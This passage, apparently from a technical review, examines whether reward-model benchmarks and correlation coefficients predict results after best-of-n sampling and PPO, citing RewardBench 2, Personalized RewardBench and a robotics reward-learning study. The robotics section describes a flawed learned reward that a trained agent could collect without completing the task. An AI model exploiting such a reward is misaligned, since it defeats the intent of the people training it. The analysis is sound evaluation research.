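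Frick and colleagues calculated Kendall tau over chatbots, not responses, so its poor result does not show that it is a bad measure of reward models. The votes in their test set compared replies from 20 chatbots. The researchers used each reward model's choices to rank the chatbots, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes. Accuracy on pairs of responses is itself a rescaled Kendall tau, so the best and worst predictors in the study are nearly the same calculation, applied to responses in one case and chatbots in the other.

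When a reward model ranks whole chatbots, its errors on individual comparisons can cancel out. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that also picks X 60% of the time, but without regard to which reply is better, ranks the two chatbots correctly. Yet it agrees with the human choice only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. In training, the reward model had to choose among responses from a single chatbot, a task for which one like this would be almost useless.

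The evidence for accuracy is weaker than a correlation of 0.77 might seem to imply, because it comes from only nine reward models. With that few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and a measure with a correlation of zero would have an interval from about −0.66 to 0.66. The researchers also tried 12 measures on 12 kinds of prompts, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. The trained chatbots' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of about 10 points either way. The intervals of the top four overlap, and the bottom four are within 4 points of one another. The votes separated a better group from a worse one but gave little information about the order within each group.

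Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results, although accuracy on the same benchmark had predicted best-of-n results well in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Part of the reason could be that Frick and colleagues chose high performers from the RewardBench leaderboard, so the scores differed little, and some developers may have tuned their models to that benchmark.

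### Shared lineage

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 with far more reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The benchmark may predict best-of-n results well partly because most of it has a similar format, in which the reward model must pick one correct reply out of four.

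They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu base, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
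| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The first nine reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores differed by 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16 sampling, yet training with them barely improved the policy.

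Other benchmarks had the same problem. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The scores all had correlations of 0.89 or more with those on RewardBench 2, and none reflected the effect of lineage. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

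The finding about lineage depends on three reward models that share one base, so it could be specific to Llama Instruct. It did hold with a weaker penalty on drift. Reward models also slightly favored responses from their own base model, which might contribute to the effect. The lineage finding agrees with the experiments in which the best reward model for one policy was among the worst for another, though harm-aware accuracy did not reliably predict those differences.

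### Totals that hide a bad reward

A robotics experiment shows another way a good ranking can produce a bad policy. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) learned rewards from videos of simulated agents pushing three blocks into a goal zone. They then used each reward to train an agent whose shape differed from those in the videos. They scored each learned reward by comparing the totals it gave 400 recorded attempts with the true totals.

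| Method | Kendall tau | Pairwise accuracy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between videos | 0.80 | 85% | Good |
| Alignment of successful videos | 0.78 | 84% | Best |
| Alignment of mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | Worst |
| Alignment within groups of similar quality | 0.52 | 71% | Good |

The method with a tau of 0.61 produced an agent that could hardly move a single block toward the goal, while the method with a tau of 0.52 worked nearly as well as the one with 0.80. Mattson and colleagues plotted the rewards over time and found that the 0.61 method gave higher rewards toward the end of a video even when the attempt had failed, so a learning agent could collect that reward without doing the task.

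Despite the error, ranking the recorded attempts by total reward put most of them in the correct order. An evaluator could have caught the error by examining the reward step by step, as the researchers did.

### Judging measures with other measures

All of these studies use a correlation to decide whether a measure predicts the outcome, so their conclusions depend on which correlation they use. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and result is 0.72, but the Spearman correlation is −0.04. A single reward model causes most of the difference. It scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered the policy's result to 38.0, and without it the Pearson correlation falls to 0.21. The benchmark could therefore identify a disastrous reward model without being able to rank the others.

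*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports four coefficients for the same rankings. Its benchmark has 2,830 pairs of good replies, and only one reply in each pair meets the particular needs of the user who asked. The paper ranks six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, and again by the results of best-of-16 and PPO with a small language model. A larger language model judged those results against each user's needs.

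| Coefficient | Best-of-16 | PPO | Average for random order | Exact reversal | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Weighted tau | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The benchmark appears to be an excellent predictor in the first row but a poor one in the last. The values in the last three columns, which follow from the formulas, account for much of this gap.

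In the version of NDCG that Ma and colleagues use, the best of six reward models gets 2⁶ − 1 = 63 points, the second best gets 31, and the rest get 15, 7, 3 and 1. The formula divides each model's points by log₂(place + 1), where place is its position in the benchmark's ranking, then adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest possible total. The best model gets so many of the points that any ranking that puts it first scores at least 0.90, and any other ranking scores at most 0.88. An NDCG of 0.92 therefore shows little more than that the benchmark put the best model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

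Rank-biased overlap measures what share of the top one, top two, top three and so on the two lists have in common. It averages these shares with weights that fall by 20% at each step. The weights add up to 1 only for an endless list. With six items they add up to 0.74, so that is the highest possible score, even for identical lists. A score of 0.57 is therefore about 77% of the maximum.

The weight of each pair in weighted tau comes from the benchmark's own ranking. If the weights came from the actual results, which are the target here, weighted tau would fall from 0.34 to 0.28 for best-of-16 and from 0.48 to 0.35 for PPO.

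One large error accounts for most of the low Spearman correlation. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six reward models, at about 54%, but gave the second-best results with both methods. InternLM2-20B was about 66% accurate and gave the worst results with both. After PPO with the 20B reward model, the small language model met users' needs less well than before training. The 7B version of InternLM2 gave the best results and also did much better than the 20B version in the human votes Frick and colleagues collected.

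Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts results. It correlates with results more strongly than accuracy on two older personalized benchmarks does, but six reward models are too few to establish their conclusion. With only six, Spearman's correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be clearly different from zero. Ma and colleagues reply that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes each reward model's accuracy more certain, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold for other reward models.

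The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16 is much better established. With 113 reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.91, or somewhat wider if we account for the many reward models that share a base or training data. But they tested only one score, and none of these studies tested the footrule or the earth mover's distance. Repeating the best-of-16 test with many measures would take little compute because the same responses can be reused for every reward model and measure, whereas a reinforcement learning test would require a separate training run for each reward model.
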